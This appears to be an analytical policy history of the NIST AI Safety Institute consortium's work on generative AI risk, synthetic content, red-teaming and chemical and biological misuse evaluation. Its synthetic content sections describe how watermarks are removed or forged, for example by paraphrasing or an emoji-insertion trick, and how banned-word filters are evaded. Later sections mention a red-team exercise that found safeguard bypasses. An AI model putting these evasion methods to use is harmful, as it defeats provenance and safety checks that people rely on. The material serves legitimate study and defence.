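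NIST did not add any of these as a separate risk. It explained that the profile covers risks that already had empirical evidence and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. It mentioned effects on jobs and the danger of many organisations relying on one model, but only as examples of wider effects. It also said future versions might add risks.

The rule makes obvious sense, since organisations need guidance on the systems they use now, but NIST did not apply it evenly. In the section on weapons, NIST reports studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond an ordinary web search, and says that some of the abilities it describes were beyond existing tools. But it kept the category and recommended monitoring the risk. The same reasoning could have justified a category for loss of control. NIST also had some research to draw on, as Murray and colleagues had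 cited several recent papers on deceptive behaviour by AI models.

Tech Policy Press' *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* accepts that the long draft needed trimming, but argues that NIST made the actions on harmful bias less specific. It points to weaker advice on involving people from several disciplines, on participatory methods and on testing for discrimination. The final text still covers all three subjects, and one action names particular statistical measures of fairness (MS-2.11-002). The complaint is therefore about how much help NIST gives with bias, which is a fair criticism for readers who need to know which method to use.

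### The voluntary reporting template

The profile suggests many actions for organisations to take but gives them no common way to report what they have done. It does suggest publishing reports on how a system performs and what the organisation has improved (MG-4.2-001), and sharing transparency reports with people inside and outside the organisation (MG-4.1-005). But NIST does not set a format for either, so two companies could both follow the advice and produce reports that are hard to compare.

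Consortium members worked on a voluntary reporting template that could help with this problem. The main source, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, reports that members presented "key findings" at the December 2024 meeting on how organisations could use the template to share data and analysis about their risk management under the profile.

NIST does not say what the findings were, what fields the template contains, who wrote it or whether any organisation tried it. The word "findings" suggests that members had at least studied how such reporting might work, but they could have done so through discussion alone. Neither the template nor any report from an organisation that used it appears to be public.

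The risk management group probably produced the template, since the template's subject matches the group's name. But NIST does not name the group responsible, and members of other groups may have helped.

It is hard to judge how useful the template would have been without seeing the form. A form that covered all 212 actions would take a lot of work to complete, while one organised around the twelve risks would be easier but might hide important differences in what companies did. Its usefulness would also depend on who received the answers. Companies could be more candid in reports shared only within the consortium, where their agreement with NIST protected confidential information, but customers and outside researchers would then learn nothing from them.

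The template is evidence that the consortium helped put the profile into practice, as Tabassi's June 2024 slide had suggested it would, but not that the consortium shaped the profile's text. Experience with the template could still influence a later version, since NIST said it planned to add subcategories, risks and actions.

Other templates with similar names serve different purposes. CSET's template helps authors write a new profile. NIST later published templates for documenting datasets and AI models in a zero draft, which is a preliminary text for private standards bodies to develop. NIST says the draft came from a project it announced in March 2025. It is unclear whether the draft used any ideas from the consortium's reporting template.

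## The synthetic content report, April to November 2024

The synthetic content working group had much more time than the risk management group to influence the NIST document closest to its work. NIST published the draft with the three others in April 2024, but did not approve the final version until 18 November, 24 weeks after public comments closed. In that time NIST made several changes that match public comments, one of them almost word for word. It did not mention the working group in the final report.

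### What the report covers

Executive Order 14110 required the report to cover methods for authenticating, tracing, labelling and detecting content. The report also had to cover ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, to test the software used for all these purposes, and to audit and maintain synthetic content. The order defined synthetic content as information that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered, so a real photograph changed with AI can count.

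The result, NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), describes techniques and their weaknesses. It has no list of suggested actions, unlike the generative AI profile, which also deals with the origin of content. NIST mostly left out laws, education and market incentives, though it warned that the techniques may need such support to succeed.

### Watermarks in the content itself

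A digital watermark is information embedded in the pixels, sounds or words of a piece of content. An overt watermark, such as a logo across a photograph, is visible. A covert watermark makes small changes that people rarely notice but matching software can detect. A simple method for images alters the least significant bits, the digits that affect a pixel's colour least. Another method works with diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into a picture. The developer puts a pattern in the starting noise and can later recover it from the finished image.

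Text is harder to watermark because a passage has fewer places to hide a signal and small changes can spoil it. One method uses the preceding text to sort the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. If half of the tokens are green at each step, an unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, and the count will usually be within about 14 of that. A passage with 140 green tokens almost certainly has the watermark.

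The method needs enough text and some freedom in the choice of words. The completion of "1 + 1 =" is almost fixed, so it cannot carry a signal. Paraphrasing the passage with a second model also weakens the signal, because it replaces many of the green tokens. NIST cites research in which repeated paraphrasing cut detection to 20 per cent for texts of about 225 words, though other work found only a slight loss of accuracy for texts longer than about 400 words. A user can also ask the model to put an emoji between words and then delete the emojis, so that the remaining tokens no longer follow the rule.

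Image watermarks have similar problems. Researchers have removed them by adding noise to an image and then using AI to reconstruct a clean version. They also proved that this works against any watermark that leaves an image's pixels close to those of the unmarked original. The proof does not cover watermarks built into a diffusion model's starting noise, but researchers with enough access to the detector or a large set of marked images have removed those too.

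Forging a watermark could do as much damage as removing one. In one experiment, researchers wrote text that detectors attributed to another model's watermark 80 per cent of the time. An attacker could use this method to make harmful content look like the output of a reputable company's system. Making detectors public lets anyone check content, but it also lets attackers test their methods against them. If developers keep their detectors private, users may have to consult a separate service for each developer. Anyone who has the code for running a model can often delete the watermarking step.

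NIST says tests of a watermark should measure how accurately a detector finds it in unmodified content, how well it withstands ordinary edits and deliberate attacks, and how much it reduces the content's quality. These goals conflict. Repeating the signal throughout an image makes it harder to erase but leaves less room for other information. Strengthening the signal creates more room but distorts the image more.

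### Signed metadata

Metadata is information about a file, such as when someone took a photograph or which AI model produced an image. Anyone with a copy of a file can usually change its metadata, so metadata is weak evidence of origin unless the creator adds a digital signature.

To sign a file, software uses a private key to compute a signature from the content and its metadata. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a pixel or a date after signing, the check fails. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, can confirm that the key belongs to a particular company or person. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, publishes a free specification for recording a file's origins and edits in this way.

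A valid signature shows that the signer attested to the metadata, but not that the metadata is true. A camera might sign a photograph that its own AI has already altered. A camera that works offline must store its private key, and a thief who extracted the key could sign false content. Attackers who compromise a certificate authority can issue valid certificates in false names.

Signed metadata often fails simply because social media platforms remove it from uploaded files. They may do so to protect users, since metadata can reveal who took a picture and where. One remedy is to store a second copy of the metadata in a trusted database and find it with a watermark or a hash, a short code computed from the content. But such databases were not yet widespread.

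NIST found little testing of how well metadata schemes work. C2PA had mainly evaluated its specification by trying to predict harms such as loss of privacy, without measuring the benefits. NIST called for quantitative tests of effectiveness and said independent analysis or red-teaming could check C2PA's assumptions.

### Automated detection

Detectors can look for signs of AI even when content has no watermark or metadata. Some check for visible mistakes, such as shadows that do not match the lighting or unnatural blinking. Others measure patterns that people cannot easily see, such as the mix of fine and coarse detail in an image or how predictable the words in a text are. Many detectors are neural networks that developers train on labelled examples of real and synthetic content.

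These detectors tend to learn the traces of particular generators, so they do worse on content from unfamiliar ones. Compression and resizing also reduce their accuracy. The results that NIST collected, mostly from 2022 to 2024, vary widely:

| Content | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| Images from generators not used in training | 61–70% accuracy in a 2023 paper; 50–62% in a 2022 paper |
| Video | 62–99% accuracy in a 2023 survey |
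| Audio | From 50% to well above 90% accuracy |
| Text of about 750 words | About a 90% chance of scoring a random AI text above a random human one |
| Short texts | Little better than chance in several studies |

People did not reliably do better than the software. A 2024 study of images, video and audio found that human judgments were near chance, which is 50 per cent accuracy when there are equal numbers of real and synthetic items.

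NIST advised testing detectors on the kinds of content they will be used on, including output from new generators, different languages and accents, and compressed or deliberately altered files. It also explained why overall accuracy can mislead. If a university checks 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human writing will flag about 100 of them. Some researchers therefore set a very low limit on the false positive rate, such as 0.01 per cent, and report how much synthetic content the detector still catches. At that limit, the university would expect one wrongly flagged essay. Fairness between groups needs a separate test, because detectors have flagged English text more often when the writer was not a native speaker.

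### Filtering and hashing abuse imagery

NIST describes several safeguards against AI-made sexual abuse imagery. Developers can remove known abuse images and other sexual content from the training data. Once a system is in use, filters can block abusive prompts and check images before users receive them. After someone has confirmed that an image is abusive, organisations can share its hash so other platforms can recognise copies without receiving the image itself.

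Each safeguard misses some material. The developers of LAION-5B, a widely used dataset of images and captions, tried to remove sexual and harmful content, but researchers still found real child abuse images in it. Even clean training data may not be enough, because models can combine things they learned from separate images. Users can get around lists of banned words by altering the spelling. It is usually impossible to judge from an intimate image of an adult whether the person consented.

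Hashing also involves a compromise. A cryptographic hash changes completely after the slightest edit, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar when two images look alike, so it can find compressed or recoloured copies, but it sometimes matches unrelated images. AI can also partly reconstruct a picture from some perceptual hashes, which could harm victims if a database leaked. (NIST apparently left out the word "not" when it wrote that hashing "will prevent all harms", since the rest of the sentence describes only a reduction.)

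The law makes these safeguards hard to test. Developers can measure how often a filter misses confirmed abuse images or blocks harmless ones. However, possessing child abuse material is generally illegal in the United States, and companies had no legal immunity for red-teaming that might produce it. Developers can also check how a system responds to prompts already associated with abuse, though NIST warned that this may miss new prompts. NIST also called for research on how the law affects such testing and on better red-teaming methods.

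### Why no single technique is enough

NIST concluded that none of these techniques is a complete solution, and that how useful each one is depends on the situation. Some can make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, an image might have both signed metadata that records its history in detail and a covert watermark that survives if a platform removes the metadata. NIST suggested several layers of protection for uses where errors are especially harmful, such as election security.

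People also have to understand the results. NIST cites research in which people trusted even honest media less when a label marked the file's history as incomplete than when there was no label. A partly working system could therefore do more harm than no system.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) quotes almost the same conclusion from the April draft. So NIST had reached its main finding before anyone commented on the draft, when the consortium's groups were still new.

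### Whom NIST credited

In the acknowledgements, NIST thanks "the community" and ten named staff members and guest researchers. It says in the summary that the report reflects public feedback and consultations with "diverse stakeholders", including those who answered its request for information. NIST does not mention the consortium or the synthetic content group anywhere in the report or its appendices.

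That omission is fairly weak evidence, because NIST also left out the Generative AI Public Working Group. NIST's web page *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* said that the public working group's work supported the assignment. NIST planned to write the draft from that work and the responses to its request for information. If "the community" includes the public working group, it could include consortium members too. But NIST named the public working group as a source on that page, which does not mention the consortium.

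Some consultation took place outside these channels. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that connects more than 100 companies, media organisations, universities and civil-society groups, said it had held a listening session with its stakeholders to inform NIST's work. It had also answered the request for information. The April draft used Partnership on AI's terms "direct disclosure", for labels that people see, and "indirect disclosure", for signals that machines read. The organisation may therefore have influenced the report before the public comment period, with the session and the written response equally plausible routes.

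The publication record for *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024) lists as authors six of the ten people named in the acknowledgements. One of the six is Kathleen Roberts, presumably the Kamie Roberts who helped present the proposed consortium groups in November 2023. The authors therefore probably knew what NIST intended the synthetic content group to do, but this does not show that they used anything from the group.

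### What public comments changed

NIST lists 48 submissions on the April draft. The senders include technology companies such as Adobe, Intel and Truepic, the child-safety organisation Thorn, three music industry associations writing jointly, and seven people writing under their own names. At least three senders were consortium members: Adobe, which is on NIST's first member list, the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. As with the profile, if a change matches a member's comment, that suggests it came through the public comment process rather than the working group.

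Four of the submissions contain requests specific enough to compare with the final text. They came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Partnership on AI, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) and the World Privacy Forum (2024). The table's column on the April draft is based on their quotations and descriptions of it, and on the assumption that the draft lacked any subject a commenter asked NIST to add.

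| Commenter | Request | April draft | Final report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Explore warning messages for users whose prompts or images trigger a filter | Absent | Suggests considering warnings, but only for child abuse material | Partly adopted |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Discuss existing hash databases, including StopNCII and Take It Down | Called for coordination without analysing existing efforts | Names StopNCII and a national child-protection database, but not Take It Down | Partly adopted |
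| Center for Democracy & Technology | Recommend a process for companies, researchers and civil society to work together | Noted the need for coordination | Notes the need but proposes no process | Not adopted |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Say who should give researchers access to data | Called for more research at least eight times | Lists research topics, but not who should provide data | Not adopted |
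| Partnership on AI | Give signed metadata its own, more detailed section | Covered it with other metadata | Has separate sections on signing and its security | Adopted |
| Partnership on AI | Use "direct" and "indirect disclosure" throughout | Explained the terms but used them inconsistently | Uses them only in the section on labels | Not adopted |
| Partnership on AI | Cover ways to show that content comes from a real person | Absent | Absent | Not adopted |
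| Future of Privacy Forum | Work out how metadata fits with a person's right to control or delete data | Recognised the need to balance usefulness and privacy | Says that being able to control or delete metadata gives people more privacy | Partly adopted |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Coordinate with other federal agencies on impersonation and fraud | Absent | Absent | Not adopted |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Explore privacy-enhancing technologies for tracking origins | Absent | Absent | Not adopted |
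| World Privacy Forum | Recognise that sharing metadata between systems exposes it to more people | Absent | Gives the same warning in nearly the same words | Adopted |
| World Privacy Forum | Cover biometric data, such as face prints, in metadata | Absent | Mentions fake media that fool biometric checks, but not biometric data in metadata | Not adopted |
| World Privacy Forum | Address risks to human rights | Warned about the privacy of vulnerable people | Says leaked metadata could, in extreme cases, enable human rights abuses | Partly adopted |

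The closest match is the World Privacy Forum's warning about shared metadata, which described such sharing as "creating multiple windows for legitimate or illegitimate access, sharing and exposure". NIST used this phrase in the final report but changed "multiple" to "many" and "or" to "and". The World Privacy Forum usually gave page numbers when it cited the draft but gave none for this sentence, so the wording was probably its own rather than the draft's.

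NIST's next sentence is about people's ability to "control or delete" their metadata, the same words the Future of Privacy Forum had used. Two matches in a row are less likely to be a coincidence than one, and they suggest that NIST staff used the comments when they revised this passage.

Two entries in the bibliography also suggest that NIST drew on the public comments. NIST recorded that it visited StopNCII's website in June 2024, soon after the Center for Democracy & Technology asked it on 31 May to discuss the service. Two other commenters, Thorn and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, also work on sexual abuse and may have made the same suggestion. The second entry is a study by "Hong, R." and colleagues, which NIST used to support a warning that existing filters miss some sexually explicit content. The study came out in May 2024, after the draft, and someone named Rachel Hong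 sent NIST a comment on 2 June. If this is the same Hong, as seems likely, the comment probably brought the study to NIST's attention.

The new sections on signed metadata are harder to attribute. C2PA, Adobe and Truepic all work on signed metadata and commented on the draft, so any of them might have made the same request as Partnership on AI. The final report's appendix of 39 technical tools is even weaker evidence of commenters' influence. It includes products from four commenters (Digimarc, Pindrop, Thorn and Truepic), but the draft already listed more than 30 tools, and these products may have been among them.

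NIST seems to have accepted technical additions more readily than requests about who should do what. It did not take up the proposals on access to data, coordination between agencies or a standing process for cooperation. This fit its decision to focus on technical methods, but it left organisations without advice on how to achieve the coordination the report says they need.

### The synthetic content group and the research agenda

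Much less is known about what the synthetic content group did. A journalist filed a records request in April 2024, but if the group kept agendas or minutes, the request would probably cover only those from its first months. NIST kept revising the report long after that. The report includes audio detection results as of September and cites the 4 November version of a proposed signing method, so the group could have contributed quite late.

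The World Privacy Forum expected the consortium to matter in this area, and its comment on the draft objected to informal standards written mainly by organisations that might later have to meet them. It asked NIST to create an internal team to ensure that the consortium's work followed the codes of conduct of established standards bodies. It also wanted the consortium to study the reliability of tests for detecting synthetic content and tracking its origins. NIST did not respond to these requests in the final report, though the report was not an obvious place to discuss the consortium's procedures.

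The US AI Safety Institute's research agenda, *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*, dated 17 October 2024, called on funders, companies, universities and civil society to support more research. It listed technical problems, including making watermarks more robust and closing security gaps in content authentication. It also asked for social science research on public trust, fraud and impersonation, and the effects of generative AI in education, counselling and caregiving. The institute was especially interested in the risks described in the synthetic content report, which was still a draft.

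The agenda mentions "digital personhood authentication", meaning ways to show that someone online is a real person. Partnership on AI had asked NIST to cover this in the report, but NIST did not. The institute may have taken the idea from that comment or from many other places, since Partnership on AI had described the problem as a growing concern across industry, the media and civil society.

The institute invited broad input by email and did not mention the consortium in its call. The working group may have helped choose the topics or review the replies, but the institute did not describe such a role.

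Synthetic content was also a focus of the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, on 20 and 21 November. The institute announced the final report on the first day, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* (2025). The meeting may explain the release date better than any step in the consortium's work. By 2026, the consortium had six task groups and no longer had one devoted to synthetic content.

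## Evaluation, red-teaming and security work up to the December 2024 plenary

The public record is thinnest for the consortium's other three groups, which covered capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. NIST released several things on these subjects in 2024, but no paper, guideline or benchmark under any of the three groups' names appears to be public. The fullest official account of members' work on these subjects is a few sentences about a December 2024 meeting.

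### Tasks and output

In these areas, NIST planned evaluation guidance and benchmarks, test environments, red-teaming guidance and secure development practices. At the November 2023 workshop, it also paired red-teaming with privacy-preserving machine learning, or ways to train models without exposing personal data. Booz Allen joined all three groups and hoped to develop "frameworks and guidance" with other members.

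NIST itself released the following on these subjects by the July 2024 deadline:

| Date in 2024 | Release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | GenAI challenge | Public tests meant to encourage better ways of evaluating generative AI |
| 28 May | ARIA | A programme for testing the risks and effects of AI in realistic use |
| 26 July | Dioptra | Free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system |
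| 26 July | Misuse-risk guidance, first draft | Guidelines on preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models |
| 26 July | Secure-software companion | Security practices for developing generative AI |

NIST could have produced most of this without the groups. Dioptra was nearly finished when the groups formed. NIST wrote in an early version of its web page on the evaluation and red-teaming tasks that it planned to base a draft on the public working group's discussions and the responses to its request for information.

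Those responses already included detailed advice on red-teaming. The AI policy think tank IAPS (2024) asked NIST to define the different types of red-teaming, because practitioners use the word for many kinds of checks. It also wanted guidance on threat modelling (working out who might cause harm and how) and on simulating persistent, well-resourced attackers.

The groups may have done work that was never published, since NIST has withheld finished work on red-teaming before. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an ARIA exercise and found 139 new ways around their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. They used the generative AI profile as their framework, and some of its categories reportedly proved too vague to be useful. A participant confirmed in the blog post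 *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report on the exercise never came out. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI testing organisation, and nothing connects it to the consortium's red-teaming group.

### The secure-software companion

NIST's secure-software companion, SP 800-218A, is the finished document closest to the safety and security group's subject. It builds on the agency's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for developing software with fewer vulnerabilities.

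That framework needs additions for AI partly because AI blurs the line between code and data. A user's plain-language request can change what a system does, and so can tampering with its training data or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers may get datasets from unknown sources, and that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly for hidden code.

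The companion keeps most of the original framework's tasks and adds AI-specific advice to them. It also introduces a practice of checking the integrity of data before using it to train or test a model (PW.3). New tasks under other practices cover protecting that data (PS.1.2), protecting the weights (PS.1.3) and continuously monitoring the systems developers work on (PO.5.3).

Under the task on weights, a company training a model should store the weights apart from the training data, give staff only the access they need, and watch for unauthorised changes. Depending on the risk, the company might add encryption, require several people to approve access, or keep the weights on machines with no network connection. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights. When the company releases the model, it should supply digital signatures or hashes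 so that customers can check that nobody has altered it.

Each task has a high, medium or low priority, which organisations can change to suit their own risks. Some commenters had wanted roughly this kind of ranking in the generative AI profile, which NIST released on the same day without one. But tasks were easier to rank in the security companion, because it deals with one kind of risk and starts from an established list of tasks.

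The advice covers developing a model and building it into other software, but not running the finished system. It also does not address privacy, bias or intellectual property. Booth and colleagues mostly explain what to do, not how to do it, although NIST was considering adding examples. They acknowledge that developers can track every change to source code but cannot easily record everything that shaped a model's final weights, which exist only after training. They advise documenting whatever the secure practices do not cover.

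Booth and colleagues thank people who sent public comments, speakers and attendees at the January 2024 workshop, and unnamed "external experts". One of the public comments is *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group*, from M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse. Booth and colleagues do not mention the consortium in their acknowledgements or source list. They also write that the expertise from industry and government came "primarily" through the workshop, which took place three weeks before NIST announced the consortium's members. This statement suggests more strongly than the missing credit does that the consortium was not the main source of that expertise.

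Some consortium members may still have contributed to the companion, although the safety and security group has no documented part in it. OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation project on the security of open-source software, hoped to offer the consortium its expertise in securing software supply chains. One task in the companion, which NIST marked as modified from the original framework, recommends recording where each software component came from and gives SLSA, a supply-chain framework that OpenSSF hosts, as an example. But SLSA was already well known, and any of the roughly 600 people at the workshop could have suggested it.

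### The December 2024 plenary

The consortium's members first met in person at the University of Maryland in December 2024. NIST gives the date as 7 December, but *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024), a notice from a member company that audits AI systems, gives 3 December. The earlier date is more likely because 7 December was a Saturday. Only members could attend, in person or online. NIST put the membership at more than 290 companies and organisations, plus some state and local governments.

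Besides the voluntary reporting template, NIST highlighted two subjects on which members presented. The first was how to improve the science of evaluating whether foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Members offered "key takeaways" on capability assessment, threat modelling and evaluation methodology. The second was the challenges and next steps in protecting models offered as a service from deliberate misuse.

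NIST did not say what the takeaways were, who presented them or which working groups they came from. The chemical and biological work probably involved the consortium's task group on that subject, perhaps with the evaluation group. The work on safeguards could have come from either the red-teaming group or the safety and security group. Werner quotes Blili-Hamelin praising the consortium as "a persistent space for outside organizations to collaborate", but reports no findings. No slides, talks or papers on either subject seem to be public.

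### Measuring chemical and biological misuse

The three areas of the chemical and biological strand match three problems that specialists discuss openly. An evaluator must find out what a model can do, decide which abilities would matter to someone planning harm, and design a test that connects the two.

In *RFI Response*, submitted to NIST in December 2024, Batalis and Venkatram (2024) of Georgetown University's CSET distinguish what a model can do from whether that capability is useful to a malicious person. A benchmark, which scores answers to a fixed set of questions, measures only capability, and a high score may not mean the model will do well on other tasks. The score also means less if the questions were in the model's training data, or once every leading model gets nearly all of them right.

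Threat modelling is difficult because different systems create different risks. A chatbot might help a non-expert find and understand information, while a specialised design tool might help an expert create something new. Systems that control laboratory equipment can carry out physical experiments. Biological risk is also hard to define, so it is often unclear which abilities an evaluator should look for.

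Uplift studies try to measure a model's usefulness by comparing how well people do a task with and without it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes them as the most direct way to measure the risk, but uses automated benchmarks as a substitute. Uplift studies are difficult partly because people differ so much. Batalis and Venkatram cite a RAND study in which differences in participants' expertise probably mattered more than access to a language model.

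If participants' scores on a harmless practice task typically differ from the average by 20 points and a model raises scores by 5, a study with ten people in each group could easily miss the effect, because chance alone would typically shift the difference between the group averages by about 9 points. The study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level, and few organisations can recruit that many suitable experts. Even a clear result would show only that the model helped with the test task, which may be far easier than causing real harm.

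These problems were still open in 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI started a group to make biological evaluations easier to compare between organisations and countries. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes tests of a model, a complete system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI on human performance. The distinction matters because a model may contain information that the complete system withholds. NTI notes that developers use such evaluations to decide whether to restrict access or strengthen safeguards, so confusing the categories could lead to the wrong decision.

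### Testing safeguards on hosted models

When a company offers a model as a service, users send requests to its servers and never receive the weights. The company can train the model to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. It can also fix a weakness after discovering it. Someone who downloads an open model can remove a separate safety filter, which may explain why members treated hosted models as a distinct problem.

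It is hard to prove that such safeguards work, because a failed attack may mean only that the tester was not good enough. If testers make 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 similar attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring might stop the attacker long before then, so testers need to examine the whole service as well as the model's refusals. The calculation also assumes that attackers will use the same methods as the testers, but a determined attacker would look for new ones.

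Results also depend on how much time, skill and access the testers had. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) argues that red-teaming should be replicable, and that what little the public knows about it comes from companies' promotional material. Without details of the method, an outsider cannot tell whether few attacks succeeded because the safeguard was strong or because the test was weak.

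A safeguard can also fail by refusing legitimate requests. A chemistry question may come from a student, a safety officer or someone planning harm, and the wording may not reveal which. A company could eliminate such misuse by refusing every chemistry question, but its model would then be useless to chemists. Evaluators therefore have to measure both kinds of error and decide how many legitimate requests can be refused to prevent one case of misuse.

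### The public request on chemical and biological models

While members discussed chemical and biological misuse inside the consortium, the institute asked the public about a closely related subject. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information Related to Responsible Development* (2024) announced a comment period that ran from 4 October to 3 December. If Werner's date is right, members presented their findings on the day it closed.

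The request was about AI models that help analyse, predict or generate chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions, including specialised protein design tools. The members' presentations dealt more broadly with foundation models in general. But the request also covered evaluation methods, safeguards and the risks of combining specialised tools with other AI models, so the institute was seeking much of the same expertise from both sources.

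Some of the public responses are detailed enough to support or challenge specific decisions. In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asks the institute to delete the word "novel" from its definition of chemical and biological AI models, because it is hard to say when an AI-generated design is new. If the institute later changed the definition, anyone could trace the change to at least one request, which is not possible for suggestions made at the plenary.

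The responses also show where experts disagree. Batalis and Venkatram doubt that testing only for harmful outputs would reveal much, because the same abilities produce useful and harmful designs, so a model that does badly on the harmful ones may just be a poor model. The Johns Hopkins researchers recognise the same overlap but think it could let developers reuse some of their existing performance tests as safety tests. They cite developers who compared two versions of a protein model, one trained without certain virus data. Leaving out the data reduced performance on viral proteins without unduly reducing it elsewhere.

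They also disagree about access to data. Batalis and Venkatram warn that limiting biological data could weaken useful models, and would rather improve public databases. The Johns Hopkins researchers want rules to prevent the release of the most sensitive data while giving legitimate researchers access. EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), from a nonprofit network of engineering biologists, says controls on public datasets are probably unworkable because researchers around the world depend on sharing the data.

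The Johns Hopkins response also recommends a forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts can share information. The consortium already brought together government scientists, companies and researchers, so either the centre wanted a more specialised forum or it did not think the consortium was filling that role.

### Private discussion and public evidence

Parts of this work need to stay private. EBRC warned that detailed evaluation results could show people how to get around a model's safeguards, and that someone looking for hazards could misuse a test designed to find them. Publishing test questions also makes them more likely to end up in training data. Companies might not share their models or code without trade secret protection, which the consortium's agreement provided.

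Private groups have another advantage over a request for information, because people can question one another and return to a problem as models change. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that specialists in areas such as chemical weapons should work continuously with AI safety institutes to develop threat models and benchmarks. Written responses with a fixed deadline are poorly suited to such continuous work.

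But these arguments mainly justify withholding test questions, detailed results and company secrets. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the general lessons members presented at the plenary, such as which parts of evaluation science need more work. The most dangerous information also probably did not circulate widely among 290 organisations, although a smaller task group may have handled more of it.

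The government had narrower channels for sensitive testing. In August 2024 the institute agreed to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. That November it formed the TRAINS Taskforce, in which defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies work together on evaluation methods and national security tests, according to NIST. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.

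Some of this more sensitive work has been published. In November 2024 NIST (2024) released a report on tests it ran with the UK's AI safety institute on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report describes the methods and results of cybersecurity tests and compares tasks from public sources with ones the testers developed privately, so readers can examine the approach without having every test question.

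A more direct comparison is DualChem, a benchmark that measures whether language models help with chemistry that could be used for either research or harm. Scale AI developed it under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the institute, the same type of contract that consortium members sign. Government experts helped decide its scope and how to classify the questions (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). The parties signed the agreement in February 2025, and Scale announced the benchmark and a research paper in October 2026. A CRADA on a sensitive subject therefore does not rule out publication, though publication may take more than a year and a half.

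The consortium did not publish its members' conclusions, so other researchers cannot check them and may spend time rediscovering them. The group that NTI helped start in 2026 is working on evaluation methodology, one of the three areas in which consortium members had reported takeaways 20 months earlier. Some of the group's experts may have known about the earlier work, but they had no published version to cite or correct.

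EBRC proposed a reasonable compromise in its response to the institute. Access to detailed methods, test sets and results would be restricted, but the experts involved would publish periodic reports on the process, including what advice they received and whether the evaluations changed any safeguards. NIST could have done this for both strands of the plenary. Even a few pages on each would have shown outsiders which problems the members considered most urgent, without revealing any test questions.

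## The misuse-risk guidance, July 2024 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute released the first draft of the misuse-risk guidance in July 2024, several months after the working groups were formed, and a much longer second draft in January 2025. Neither draft mentions the consortium. But one consortium member publicly asked NIST to involve one of the consortium's task forces in the revision, and that request is some of the best evidence of what the groups had and had not done by then.

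### What the guidance asks of developers

The guidance covers the risk that someone will deliberately use a powerful AI model to cause serious harm, but not the risk of accidents. Its main examples are developing weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and generating sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent.

The guidance applies to "dual-use foundation models", a term from Executive Order 14110. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and can be used for many purposes. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

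The condition about dangerous tasks is much harder to apply than the one about size. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment by Schuett, Williams and other GovAI researchers with the same title as the guidance, estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the conditions on size and training. The researchers thought few of these models, if any, posed serious risks, but companies might be too cautious if they could not tell. They suggested naming some models that were probably covered, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some that were not, such as models that handle only images. The institute kept the order's definition.

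The guidance has seven objectives, which the institute renamed between the drafts but kept in the same order:

| Second draft | First draft | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Forecast the model's abilities, list who might misuse it and how, and estimate the harm |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Match safeguards to the expected abilities and plan the time and resources they need |
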